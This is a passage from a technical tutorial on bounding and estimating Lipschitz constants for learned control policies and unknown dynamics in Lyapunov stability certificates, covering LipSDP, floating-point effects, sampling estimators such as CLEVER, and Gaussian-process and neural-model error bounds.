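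In d dimensions, the corner of a square grid cell is √d half-widths from the centre in the 2-norm, compared with d in the 1-norm. For the same τ, a six-dimensional grid therefore needs 6³ = 216 times fewer points with the 2-norm. How much of this reduction remains depends on the Lyapunov function v. If v is twice the Euclidean distance from the goal, L_v is 2 in both norms and the full reduction remains. If v = 2(|x₁| + |x₂|) in two dimensions, L_v rises from 2 to 2.83 and the reduction disappears.

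Suppose the constants of the earlier example, L_v = 2 and L_f = 1.1 with a margin of 0.05, hold in the 2-norm, and the example network is the policy. The plain product of 9.62 gives an L_Δv of 23.3 and a grid of just over 658² points. The LipSDP bound gives an L_Δv of 11.3 and a grid of just over 320² points. With six state variables and the same constants, the plain product requires 75 times as many grid points as the LipSDP bound.

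A user who wants to keep the 1-norm theorem can convert the constant instead. The 1-norm of a list of m numbers is at most √m times its 2-norm, and the 2-norm of the state difference is at most its 1-norm. So if L is a 2-norm bound for a policy with m actions, √m L is a 1-norm bound. The bound doubles for four actions and stays the same for one, so 4.12 is also a valid 1-norm bound for the example network, where the true constant is 4.

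Fazlyab and colleagues give a general formula that converts a Lipschitz constant in the 2-norm to a bound for an output in the p-norm and an input in the q-norm by multiplying it by n^(1/p − 1/q). Their derivation needs p to be at most 2 and q at least 2, and outside that range the bound can be too low. For example, the policy that sends one input x to the two actions (x, x) has constant √2 in the 2-norm and 2 in the 1-norm. With p = q = 1 the factor is 1, so the formula gives a bound of √2 instead of at least 2.

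When the action has few components, a tighter bound can avoid part of the factor √m. The 1-norm of an action difference is the largest of the sums ±Δu₁ ± Δu₂ ± …, and each sum is the output of a single-output network. Running LipSDP once for each of the 2^(m−1) sign patterns and taking the largest result gives a valid 1-norm bound. This bound is never larger than √m L, because the weights that prove L also work for every sign pattern.

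### Solver tolerance and rounding

Everything so far assumes exact arithmetic, but a semidefinite solver stops when its conditions hold to within a tolerance, which Xue and colleagues set to 10⁻⁶. The matrix it returns may therefore have a slightly negative eigenvalue, in which case ρ is not yet a proven bound. In the example network, weights 1 and 6.75 with ρ = 17 give a smallest eigenvalue of about −0.00005, which a solver with a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ would accept. The bound is still correct here because 17 is the true squared Lipschitz constant, but this matrix doesn't prove it.

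The remedy is to keep the solver's weights and recompute ρ from them. Syed and Hu prove that any diagonal weights satisfying one inequality per hidden layer give a valid bound, and they provide a formula for it. For one hidden layer, the user checks that 2T − A2ᵀA2 is positive definite and computes the largest eigenvalue of S. Small errors in the weights have little effect here, since changing 6.8 to 6.75 raised ρ by only 0.0009. This network is small enough to check the result by hand. With ρ = 17.001, the diagonal entries of ρI − S are 0.717 and 11.899. Their product is 8.5303, which exceeds the squared off-diagonal entry of 8.5291, so the matrix is positive definite. For a larger network, a program can do the same check in exact fractions, or in ordinary arithmetic with a bound on the rounding error.

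The final eigenvalue or norm needs the same care. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, notes that power iteration, the usual method for computing a matrix's 2-norm, approaches it from below. Starting from the input (1, 0), the first step on the matrix A1 gives 4.123 and the second gives 4.3026, but the true norm is 4.3028. Gram iteration approaches the norm from above. It repeatedly multiplies the matrix by its own transpose and takes a root of the sum of the squared entries, which gives 4.3035 after one multiplication. Murray runs it in double precision while tracking the rounding error, and proves that the result is never below the true norm.

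Syed and Hu suggest power iteration for computing the norms in their formulas. Its error matters only for the last norm, where an underestimate directly lowers the bound. In a hidden layer, a slight underestimate has the same effect as a slightly larger factor, and any factor below 2 is allowed.

The policy also runs in floating-point arithmetic, so it isn't exactly the function that LipSDP analyses. Rounding can make two outputs differ by a fixed amount however close their inputs are, and Murray notes that the executed network is therefore not Lipschitz for any constant. His method for image classifiers uses the Lipschitz constant of the network in exact arithmetic and separately bounds how far the executed network deviates from it.

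The same approach would work in the grid test. If the executed action is always within e of the exact one, the deviation can occur at both the grid point and the state it covers, so the allowance grows by 2 L_v L_f e. In the system 1.2x + u with e = 10⁻⁶, this adds 0.0000024 to an allowance of 0.0316. This increase matters only close to the goal, where the margin is just as small.

The deviation can be much larger in an unusual network. Murray added a bias of a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and cancelled it in the output layer. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 98.40 to 98.33 percent. Biases don't affect the Lipschitz constants, so a formally verified certifier that works in exact arithmetic still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, Murray found another image within the certified distance that the executed network classified differently.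 On a similarly altered network for colour photographs, he refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9 percent. The same search found no false certificates in the three original networks.

An ordinary policy is unlikely to have such biases, but LipSDP would give the same bound with or without them. In Murray's altered network, the deviation grew by about six orders of magnitude. In the one-dimensional system, raising e from 10⁻⁶ to 1 would add 2.4 to the allowance, while the margin never exceeds 0.6.

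## Estimating constants from samples

A LipSDP bound has to allow for the worst possible biases and for states that the system never visits. Sampling avoids both problems by evaluating the function at many states and keeping the steepest slope. This takes a few lines of code and works for any function that the user can evaluate or measure, even one without a known formula. But the result is only an estimate, and more samples don't turn it into an upper bound.

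### Slopes and gradients

The slope estimator draws pairs of states and returns the largest ratio of output change to input change. The gradient estimator draws single states and returns the largest gradient norm. A gradient norm is a limit of such ratios, so both estimators approach the Lipschitz constant from below.

Nazarov, Gehret and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity* that automatic differentiation, the usual way to compute gradients, can return wrong values at kinks. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − x is zero everywhere, but automatic differentiation gives it a slope of −1 at x = 0 if it treats the slope of ReLU at 0 as 0. Random samples almost never hit a kink, but a regular grid can.

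The gradient estimator usually gets closer to the true constant than the estimator based on pairs of states. On the example network, the states (0.5, −0.5) and (0.8, −0.2) both lie in the steep region, where only the first neuron is on, but the slope between them is 1.5 in the 1-norm. A gradient sampled anywhere in this region gives the true constant of 4, but a pair of states gives 4 only if they differ in x₁ alone.

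### A check that succeeds too early

If the user draws states uniformly from the square between −1 and 1, the steep region fills 41 percent of it, and ten samples all miss that region in about one case in 200. But a learner may instead reuse states that the trained system has visited. Suppose these all lie in the box within 0.1 of (0.4, 0.8) in each coordinate. Both neurons are on throughout the box, so neither estimator can return more than 2.

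With L_v = 2, L_f = 1.1 and a margin of 0.05, as in the grid arithmetic, an L_π of 2 requires a grid of just over 344² points, while the true constant requires just over 520². On the coarser grid, τ is 0.0058 and the correct allowance is 13 × 0.0058 = 0.076. A grid point with a margin of 0.05 still passes because the program subtracts only 8.6 × 0.0058. The theorem then no longer rules out a rise in v of up to 0.026 between grid points.

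A common precaution is to multiply the estimate by a safety factor. A factor of 2 would be just enough here. For the policy with the spike, samples that miss the spike give an estimate of 0.8, so the factor would need to be 39.

### Extrapolating beyond the largest sample

Extreme value theory gives a less arbitrary correction. It describes how the maximum of a batch of random samples varies from batch to batch, and this variation helps estimate how far the batch maxima fall below the true maximum.

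The function ½x² on the interval from 0 to 1 has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and its slope at a uniformly random state is uniform between 0 and 1. The largest of 100 sampled slopes is 0.990 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0098. For this distribution, the standard deviation almost equals the average gap between the largest sampled slope and the true constant, so adding it to the average maximum gives 1.000. The relation between the standard deviation and the gap is different for other distributions, so the method must also estimate that relation from the sampled maxima.

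The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem makes this possible. If the maximum of ever larger batches, suitably shifted and rescaled, has a limiting distribution that is not concentrated at one point, then that distribution belongs to one of three families: Gumbel, Fréchet or reverse Weibull. Of the three, only the reverse Weibull distribution has a finite upper end. The probability that a batch maximum is at most w is then

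exp(−((a − w)/b)^c) for w < a,

with end point a, scale b and shape c. In the example, a = 1, b = 0.01 and c = 1. Wood and Zhang (1996), in *Estimation of the Lipschitz constant of a function*, fit this distribution to the largest slopes between sampled pairs and use a as the estimate.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) adapts the idea to image classifiers in a score called CLEVER, which estimates how far an image can change before the classifier assigns it to another class. The score is the predicted class's lead over the other class divided by the local Lipschitz constant of that lead, much as a decrease margin divided by L_Δv gives the grid radius. To estimate the constant, Weng and colleagues draw 500 batches of 1,024 random images around the original, keep the largest gradient norm in each batch and fit the end point of the distribution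 to these maxima.

They also tried Wood and Zhang's slopes on the same networks. On a handwritten-digit classifier, a strong attack changed the prediction to the least likely class with an average input change of 2.4 in the 2-norm. The average CLEVER score was 1.3, but the score from slopes was 9.9. A correct score cannot exceed the size of a change that alters the class, so the slopes greatly underestimated the constant. This is probably because the slope between two random points measures the gradient only along the line between them. With 784 inputs, a random direction typically captures about 1/28 of the gradient's length. With six inputs it captures about 0.4, so slopes are less misleading for a policy with a few state variables.

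CLEVER also underestimated some constants. On Inception-v3, 25 percent of the images had a score above the change that the same attack needed when the target was the least likely class, and 15 percent did when the target was the runner-up. On two other large networks, at most 4 percent did. Weng and colleagues note that the scores on Inception-v3 were too high by only a fairly small amount. But the true failure rate may be higher, because an attack reveals an underestimate only if it finds a small enough change, and a weaker attack on the same networks revealed none.

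The usual safeguard is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the sampled maxima with the fitted distribution and rejects the fit if they differ too much. It accepted the fit for nearly all images on every network, so it must have accepted most of the fits that gave a false score.

### What the confidence level covers

Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, use the method for control and add a confidence level. They train a neural network model g of unknown dynamics f and need the Lipschitz constant of the error f − g, which limits how wrong the model can be between training points. Because nobody can differentiate the true system, they use slopes:

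1. Draw a batch of pairs and keep the largest slope, then repeat this for many batches.
2. Fit the reverse Weibull distribution to get the end point a and its standard error s.
3. Stop with a failure message if the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejects the fit at the 5 percent level.
4. Return a + 1.96s, the upper end of a confidence interval, which should exceed the true constant with probability 0.975.

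The largest model error is then at most this constant times the largest distance to the nearest training point, plus the largest error at the training points. A planner uses this bound to keep the simulated robots away from states where the model is unreliable.

| Simulated system | Samples for the constant | Fitted end point | Added for confidence | Bound on tracking error | Worst error observed |
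|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-variable example | 1,000 | 0.117 | 0.0007 | 0.215 | 0.199 |
| Quadrotor | 1,000,000 | 0.205 | 0.011 | 0.134 | about 0.01 |
| Robot arm | 275 | 0.087 | 0.001 | 0.111 | 0.038 |
| Robot arm with obstacles | 1,696 | 0.156 | 0.010 | 0.111 | 0.107 |

No run exceeded its bound, which is encouraging. However, the test runs stayed close to the training data by design, and a run can stay within its bound even if the estimated constant is too low.

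The probability of 0.975 covers only the uncertainty of the fitted end point, and it assumes that the batch maxima follow a reverse Weibull distribution exactly. The correction is only 0.6 to 6 percent of the end point, so it can't make up for a steep region that the samples missed. Knuth and colleagues say that the probability is valid only in the limit of infinitely large batches. The 275 samples for the arm make at most 137 separate pairs, which the method must divide among the batches or reuse. The usual theory behind the standard error formula requires a shape c above 2, but the shape is 1 in the example with ½x².

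The search for a suitable region is a further weakness. Knuth and colleagues enlarge the region around the training data and re-estimate the constant until the error bound is smaller than the region's radius. An estimate that is too low makes the search stop earlier, so this rule favours underestimates. The probability that the estimate is high enough holds for a region chosen in advance, but this search uses the estimates to choose the region.

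The gradient of a ReLU network takes only finitely many values, so a large enough batch almost always contains the one with the largest norm, and the batch maxima no longer vary. On the example network, a batch of 1,024 states from the whole square practically always gives 4. The theorem doesn't apply to such a distribution, so for a large ReLU network the fitted curve can describe the maxima well only while the batches are too small to include a state from the steepest region.

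### A steep cell that the samples miss

The spike in the policy is easy to find by sampling in one dimension. It takes up 1 percent of the interval, so 1,000 gradients at random points all miss it with probability about 0.00004. With more state variables, a similar flaw can be much harder to find.

In this example, the system consists of six copies of 1.2x + u, each with its own action and the policy −0.8x, and v is the sum of the absolute values of the six states. L_Δv is still 3.16. With a grid spacing of 0.02 in each direction, τ is 0.06 and the allowance is 0.19. The margin is 0.6v, so every grid point with v ≥ 0.32 passes. If we assume that the states closer to the goal are safe, the check certifies the level set v ≤ 1 with about 1.4 billion grid points, which is feasible on a fast computer.

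Suppose the policy changes only in the grid cell where every state variable lies between 0.10 and 0.12. Each action now rises from the edges of the cell towards its centre, by 0.066 at the highest point. At the centre, each action is −0.088 + 0.066 = −0.022 and the next state is 1.2 × 0.11 − 0.022 = 0.11, so a system that starts there never moves. The policy is unchanged at the cell's corners, which are grid points. The true L_π is now 40.4, about 50 times higher.

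With the settings of Weng and colleagues, 512,000 random gradients from the level set hit this cell in about one run out of 2,700. In all other runs the estimate is 0.8 and the check succeeds. To have a 95 percent chance of finding the cell, the user would need about four billion samples, three times the number of grid points. The fit would not help, because even if the rest of the policy were slightly curved, so that the batch maxima varied, the fitted end point would be the steepest slope of the curved part.

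A trained policy probably has no bump of exactly this kind, but a certificate should not depend on that guess. Goodfellow (2018) points out in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound", and gives a more ordinary example. He inserts a staircase function that rounds the input to 255 levels per unit, with a steep ramp between levels. This barely changes the network's output, but makes its gradient zero except on the ramps. A sensor that rounds its readings would have the same effect on a policy. If the ramps take up a thousandth of each step, the policy −0.8x has slope −800 on them, and 500 randomly sampled gradients are all zero about 61 percent of the time. The slope estimator does better, because pairs of points far apart still give about 0.8, but that is a thousand times too low.

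*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018), a reply, argues that CLEVER samples so many perturbed images that it is likely to escape regions with uninformative gradients, and treats rounding layers as a separate case. That is a reasonable defence of a score used to compare classifiers, but it doesn't help a certificate, which has to hold for the specific policy being certified. Goodfellow also points out that a user with a good score can't tell a robust network from one on which the estimator failed.

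### How many samples would be enough

No fixed number of samples is enough to estimate the Lipschitz constant of every function, because a steep region can always be narrow enough to fall between the samples. Any guarantee therefore needs either an extra assumption or a weaker conclusion.

*Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) estimates the constant from slopes, corrected for bounded noise in the inputs and outputs. It requires at least (1/ε) ln(1/δ) samples, which is 300 for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. With probability above 1 − δ, the share of sampled cases that break the estimated bound is then below ε. This doesn't imply that the estimate is close to the true constant, although the paper concludes that it is. A bound of 0.8 may hold in more than 99 percent of cases even when the true constant is 31.4 or 40.4. The grid check needs a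 bound that holds for every pair of states.

*Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) instead analyses how close the largest slope comes to the true constant in the worst case, where the gradient reaches its maximum at a single point. To measure the slope there, the samples must include two states on opposite sides of that point, almost in line with the gradient. For n samples of a function with q inputs and a tolerance δ, the failure probability is at most

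3 exp(−nκδ^(2q − 1)),

where κ depends on q. With δ = 0.1, the power of δ is 10⁻³ for two inputs and 10⁻¹¹ for six. If κ stayed the same, six inputs would need a hundred million times as many samples.

Other results describe what happens as the data grow. *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) picks its estimate from a fixed list of candidate constants. The estimate becomes a valid bound after finitely many evaluations, but the user cannot tell when this has happened. In *On the Sample Complexity of Lipschitz Constant Estimation*, Huang, Roberts and Calliess (2023) prove lower bounds on the number of samples needed, with and without noise, and propose a faster least-squares method that converges to the true constant.

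*A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (Keslin, 2026) states that nobody can estimate an upper bound without sampling every point. Despite its title, the note constructs a lower confidence bound. For each candidate constant, the method checks whether any function with that constant fits the noisy measurements well enough, and returns the smallest candidate that passes. The true constant is above this estimate with probability at least 1 − α, and the estimate converges to it as the number of samples increases. Keslin suggests a large α to make an overestimate more likely. But a large α only weakens the guarantee that the estimate is below the true constant, so for any given amount of data the estimate may still be too low.

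Nazarov and colleagues try to choose samples more effectively. Their method divides the domain into subregions and gives each a score that combines the largest gradient found there with a bonus for having few samples and varied gradients. It then draws the next state from the subregion with the highest score. With 60,000 evaluations per run, the method gave higher, and therefore better, estimates than uniform sampling. But the bonus depends on variation in the gradients. In the six-variable example, the gradient is the same everywhere outside the altered cell, so nothing directs the samples towards that cell.

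### What a certificate may claim

A grid check with an estimated constant proves a conditional result. In the example with two state variables, it proves that the decrease condition holds in the checked region if L_π is at most 2. This result is true, but it doesn't apply to this policy because L_π is 4. A user who later runs LipSDP will find out whether the result is safe to rely on. A certificate should therefore state the assumed constant next to its conclusion, along with how the user obtained it and in which norm.

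A certificate may drop the condition only if the estimate has a proven failure probability η. The level set is then a region of attraction with probability at least 1 − δ − η, where δ is the failure probability of the dynamics model. If δ is 0.05 and the user estimates three constants, each with a failure probability of 0.025, the guarantee falls from 95 to 87.5 percent. Knuth and colleagues, who also need three constants, multiply the probabilities to get 0.975³ = 0.927, which requires independent samples for each constant. Adding the failure probabilities gives 0.925 without that requirement. Both results are only nominal, because the 0.975 holds only for infinitely large batches.

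Re-estimating L_π during learning adds to the failure probability in the same way. If a learner changes the policy ten times and estimates L_π each time with η = 0.025, the chance of at least one underestimate can be as high as 25 percent. To keep the total at 0.025, the learner must use η = 0.0025 in each round. Each estimate also needs new samples, because training that penalises large gradients at certain states makes them small there, while gradients between those states may still be large.

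### Where estimates are useful

An estimate is a proven lower bound on the constant, so it can show that a constant in the code is too low. In the notebook that passes 0.25 to the check for partly known dynamics, one measured slope above 0.25 would have shown this.

A lower bound can also show that a tighter upper bound is not worth computing. If a sampled gradient of a policy has norm 10, the check needs at least 9.7 × 10²⁰ points with the six-variable numbers from the grid arithmetic, no matter which method bounds L_π. The user can skip the semidefinite program and retrain the policy with a stronger penalty on its slope. Because a few thousand gradients take little time to compute, a user can compare many training settings this way and compute a proven bound only for the best one.

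The true constant lies between the sampled estimate and an upper bound. For the example network, one sampled gradient from the steep region matches the LipSDP bound to three decimal places, so the constant is known to that precision. Nazarov and colleagues found much larger gaps on classifiers that tell the digits 1 and 7 apart. For the largest network they report, the LipSDP bound was at least 356 percent above the sampled estimate. They take this as evidence that LipSDP is very loose, which is plausible because their estimates stayed close to the exact constants on the networks small enough for exact computation. But they had no exact constant for the largest network, so its true value could be anywhere between the two numbers.

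Samples where the policy is steep also help to find counterexamples. These need no Lipschitz constant, since a single state where v doesn't fall refutes the certificate. In the one-dimensional policy with the spike, a random sample might land on 0.507. There v falls from 0.507 to 0.417, so the sample passes the decrease test. But the policy's slope at 0.507 is 29.8, so the next state rises 31 times as fast as the state itself. A search that moves to the right reaches 0.51, where the system stays still and v doesn't fall.

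## Lipschitz constants for unknown dynamics

Upper bounds on L_π and L_v come from the networks' weights. A real machine has no weights, so any bound on L_f depends on an assumption about the machine. The assumption can concern the equations of motion, the smoothness of the dynamics those equations leave out, or the density of the measurements used to train a model.

### Constants from the equations of motion

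For a pendulum, an engineer can derive L_f from a range for each physical parameter. One Euler step of length h takes the angle ψ and the angular velocity ω to

ψ + hω and ω + h((g/l) sin ψ − (λ/ml²) ω + u/(ml²)).

In the 1-norm, the constant for each input is the largest total change in the next state per unit change in that input. Suppose h is 0.01 s, the mass is between 0.1 and 0.2 kg, the length is between 0.45 and 0.55 m, and the friction is between 0 and 0.1.

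| Input | Change in the next state | Worst case | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle | 1 + hg/l | shortest rod | 1.218 |
| Angular velocity | h + 1 − hλ/(ml²) | no friction | 1.010 |
| Torque | h/(ml²) | shortest and lightest rod | 0.494 |

The split constants are therefore L_f,x = 1.218 and L_f,u = 0.494. For a rod known to weigh 0.15 kg and measure 0.5 m, they would be 1.196 and 0.267. Mass hardly affects L_f,x, because gravity accelerates light and heavy rods equally, but it strongly affects L_f,u. With L_π = 10, the closed-loop bound is 6.2 for the parameter ranges and 3.9 for the exact values. With two state variables, the ranges require about twice as many grid points as the exact values.

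The real rod moves continuously, so the Euler step only approximates its motion. If two rods receive the same constant torque, the 1-norm distance between their states grows at a rate of at most g/l, or 21.8 per second. Over one step, the distance grows by a factor of at most e^0.218 = 1.244, and the same argument raises the torque part to 0.552. A certificate for the real pendulum should use these slightly larger numbers.

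The derived L_f is reliable only if the equations describe the system accurately. If the rod can hit a hard stop, two rods that start a time step arbitrarily close together can end it with velocities in opposite directions, because one has just bounced and the other has not yet reached the stop. No finite L_f exists in that case. Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019) nevertheless note in *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control* that simple physical models often give a bound on L_f for control systems.

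### Constants from a kernel

In *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems*, Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues (2016) use g for the part of the dynamics missing from the equations and assume that its norm in the kernel's function space is at most B. This space consists of weighted sums of copies of the kernel centred at different points, and the limits of such sums. If g has weights αᵢ at the points xᵢ, its squared norm is the sum of αᵢαⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs (i, j).

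The most common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2ℓ²)),

where s sets the typical size of g and ℓ the distance over which its values stay related. A single bump of height a has norm a/s.

The value of g at x equals the inner product of g with the copy of the kernel centred at x. The difference g(x) − g(x′) is then the inner product of g with the difference between two copies, which is at most B times the distance d between them. Fiedler (2023), in *Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, gives this as a classic result. For the squared-exponential kernel,

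d² = k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′) = 2s²(1 − exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2ℓ²))) ≤ s²‖x − x′‖²/ℓ²,

because 1 − e^(−t) is at most t. Hence

L_g ≤ B s/ℓ.

B s/ℓ is the smallest constant that holds for every such g, because the function B s (x/ℓ) exp(−x²/(2ℓ²)) has norm B and slope B s/ℓ at zero. To get L_f, the user adds the constant of the known part. If several coordinates of the next state have an unknown part, the constants of those parts add up in the 1-norm.

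The 2016 paper instead sets L_g² to 2B times the largest value of the kernel times the largest slope of the kernel. Doubling g doubles its norm and its slopes, but increases this L_g only by a factor of √2. For s = ℓ = 1 and B = 10, the formula gives 3.5, although the function above reaches a slope of 10. One lemma in the paper treats B as a bound on the squared norm, which corrects the dependence on B, but the formula still gives too small a value when ℓ is small. The proof uses only the kernel's first derivative, and Fiedler points out that a Lipschitz continuous kernel does not directly give Lipschitz continuous functions. The squared distance d² has to shrink with the square of ‖x − x′‖, which is a condition on second derivatives.

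### One number behind both halves of the test

The same B also sets the width of the Gaussian process intervals. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give a formula for their half-width β, in standard deviations, that a program can evaluate:

β = B + (R/√λ) √(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

δ is again the failure probability, K holds the kernel values between the measured inputs, R is a statistical bound on the size of the noise, and λ is the noise variance in the model (not the friction). The noise term can be computed from the data and a noise bound, but B must come from another source.

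B therefore enters the decrease test twice, through βσ at the grid points and through L_f between them. Suppose the system 1.2x + u has an unknown part g(x), so that under the policy u = −0.8x the next state is 0.4x + g(x). Here g is a bump of height 0.3 at x = 0.5, with ℓ = 0.1 and s = 0.1, so its norm is 3. At x = 0.5 the next state is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, so a system that starts there stays there. The learner has nearly noise-free measurements at 0.2 and 0.8, where the bump is only 0.003 high. The Lyapunov function v is |x|.

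| At the grid point 0.5, with τ = 0.01 | B = 1 | B = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Bound on the slope of g | 1 | 3 |
| L_Δv | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| Highest next state | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Limit for passing | 0.476 | 0.456 |
| Result | passes | fails |

With B = 1, every grid point with |x| ≥ 0.25 passes. If the user assumes that states closer to the goal are safe, the check wrongly certifies every state from −1 to 1. Both parts of the test are wrong, since the interval at 0.5 misses the bump and the bump's steepest slope is 1.8, above the assumed maximum of 1. A finer grid would not help, and the two measurements are consistent with B = 1.

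Physical knowledge of a machine can give a lower limit on B. If the unknown part can reach a slope of L, then B must be at least Lℓ/s. But it is hard to see what knowledge would give an upper limit. Fiedler and colleagues call such a bound very difficult to derive from reasonable prior knowledge, and consider this difficulty a central obstacle to practical use. They studied SafeOpt, a family of algorithms that tune a system while trying only settings shown to be safe. To the best of their knowledge, every implementation had replaced the theoretical β with a heuristic and so had lost its safety guarantee.

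In their 2016 pendulum experiment, Berkenkamp and colleagues used a width of 2 standard deviations, far less than the theory requires. The theory sets the squared width to 2B + 300γ ln³(n/δ), where γ measures how much n measurements can reveal about g. For n = 100, δ = 0.01 and γ = 1, the width is at least 484 standard deviations. The newer formula gives a much smaller width, but with R = √λ it allows β = 2 only if δ is above 0.135 and g is zero.

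The assumption can also fail outright. The function space of the squared-exponential kernel contains no polynomial except zero, so if the pendulum model omits friction that is proportional to the angular velocity, no finite B exists. Adding a linear kernel solves this problem, and both pendulum experiments of Berkenkamp and colleagues include one. Lederer and colleagues object more generally that the function space shrinks as the kernel gets smoother, and that for the squared-exponential kernel it contains only analytic functions. A motor's torque limit puts a kink in the dynamics, so they are not analytic.

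### Estimating B or doing without it

Fiedler and colleagues propose LoSBO, an algorithm whose safety guarantee requires a Lipschitz constant and a noise bound but not B. Applying this to the decrease test would mean replacing the interval βσ with the noise bound plus L_g times the distance to the nearest measurement. In the example with the bump, a correct L_g of 1.82 and the measurement at 0.2 allow g(0.5) to be as large as 0.55, so the test rightly fails. Both halves still depend on L_g, but an engineer can derive it from masses and lengths.

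*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) counters that a Lipschitz constant is about as hard to estimate as the norm, which is true if both have to come from data. The argument is weaker for a machine whose equations are known up to a few parameters, because those equations bound the Lipschitz constant but give little information about the norm bound B.

The alternative is to estimate B. In *PACSBO*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) compute an upper bound on the norm from data. They let the norm differ between regions, much like a local Lipschitz constant, which makes the method less conservative. They also test it on hardware. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* proves safety for the whole algorithm that uses the estimate, whereas the earlier work had guarantees only for the estimate.

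The norm of the fitted function underestimates the true norm. In the example, the fit through the two measurements has a norm of 0.05, while the true norm is 3. Removing the bump would change the measurements by only 0.003. A safe bound therefore needs an extra assumption, as with sampled Lipschitz constants, but here the assumption is about which functions are likely.

### Random functions and their slopes

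Lederer and colleagues make the assumption about likely functions explicit. They treat the unknown function as a random draw from the Gaussian process, which then also determines how steep the function is likely to be. The derivative of such a draw is itself a Gaussian process. For the squared-exponential kernel, the slope at any one state has standard deviation s/ℓ, and the theorem bounds the largest slope over the whole region. For a function of one variable on an interval of length r, the Lipschitz constant is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

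√(2 ln(2/δ)) s/ℓ + 12√6 max(s/ℓ, √(r L′)),

where L′ is the Lipschitz constant of the derivative's kernel, 1.38 s²/ℓ³ in this case.

With s = ℓ = 1, r = 2 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 52. Rice's formula, which gives the average number of times a random function crosses a level, shows that 3.1 is enough for the same probability. Lederer and colleagues also found the theorem's bound 10 to 100 times too large for a test function of two variables whose true constant is 1.03.

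This did no harm in their application, a formula for the tracking error of a robot. The formula uses a grid only inside its proof, so the spacing τ can be 10⁻⁸ although no computer could evaluate that many points. In the test, L_f multiplies τ, so a smaller τ can offset a large L_f and widens the interval only slightly. Apart from small correction terms, the interval extends at most 9.6 standard deviations on each side for τ = 10⁻⁸ and 10.5 for τ = 10⁻¹⁰. In a decrease check, by contrast, the computer must evaluate every grid point. If L_g dominates the allowance, a constant 17 times too large requires about 290 times as many points with two state variables and 24 million times as many with six.

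Lederer and colleagues warn that the steepest slope of the Gaussian process's prediction underestimates the Lipschitz constants of the functions the process describes. Between the measurements at 0.2 and 0.8, for example, the prediction is almost flat.

The probability also means something different here. In the bound with B, only the noise is random. Here the function is random too, so "99 percent" refers to systems drawn from the prior, and a user with one particular robot has to believe that the prior describes it. The two assumptions contradict each other, because a function drawn from a squared-exponential process has an infinite norm in the kernel's function space with probability 1. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove their theorem for a finite norm but treat the pendulum's error as a random draw in the experiment.

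Choosing s and ℓ already requires knowledge of the slope. *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021) calls a probabilistic Lipschitz constant a preliminary requirement for suitable kernel parameters. *Episodic Gaussian Process-Based Learning Control with Vanishing Tracking Errors* (2023) derives the constant from the prior because it is not always known in advance. Each step is reasonable, but a user who chooses the kernel parameters from a Lipschitz constant and then derives a constant from the resulting prior gets a looser constant than the original.

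### Neural network models and their error

A user may also train a neural network φ to approximate the unknown dynamics f. The network's weights are known, so the methods used for policies can also bound its Lipschitz constant. But the certificate has to hold for the real system, so the user also needs to know how far φ can be from f where there are no data.

Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees*, bound this error in continuous time, where f gives the rate of change of the state. Let (y, w) be the sample nearest to a state-action pair (x, u), at most δ away. Between the two pairs, f changes by at most K_f δ and φ by at most K_φ δ, where K_f and K_φ are their Lipschitz constants. At the sample itself the two differ by at most α. So everywhere

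‖f − φ‖ ≤ K_f δ + α + K_φ δ.

If the gradient of v has length at most M, replacing φ by f raises the rate of change of v by at most M times this error. So v falls under f if it falls at a rate of more than β under φ, where β (here a margin, not the width of an interval) exceeds M times the error. A solver checks this condition under φ directly on the network, without a grid.

By their stability theorem, if φ is accurate enough, a v that passes this check also decreases along the real system's trajectories outside a small ball around the goal. Inside the ball, they assume that a quadratic Lyapunov function from the system's linear approximation establishes stability. The method therefore requires the system's linear approximation at the goal to be known, and they also assume a known K_f.

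| | Vehicle following a circular path | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| K_f, real system | 45 | 33.2 |
| K_φ, network | 108 | 633.8 |
| Distance to the nearest sample, δ | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |
| Largest error at a sample, α | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| Bound on the model error | 0.022 | 0.038 |
| Slope of v, M | 4.43 | 0.51 |
| M times the error | 0.099 | 0.0196 |
| Required rate of decrease, β | 0.1 | 0.02 |

Both examples barely satisfy the inequality. For the pendulum, K_f is exactly the gradient norm of the true equation of motion with a mass of 0.15 kg and a length of 0.5 m, so it is a constant from physics. An error in it would matter little, because the inequality holds for K_f up to about 50, which corresponds to a mass of only 0.09 kg.

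The weak point is K_φ, which Zhou and colleagues compute with LipSDP-Network, the variant that can return a number below the true constant. If a proven bound were above 651, the pendulum's inequality would fail. Their value of 634 is also probably far too large, since a good approximation of a function with constant 33 should not need a constant that high. If K_φ were also 33, δ could be ten times as large, which with three inputs would require about a thousand times fewer samples.

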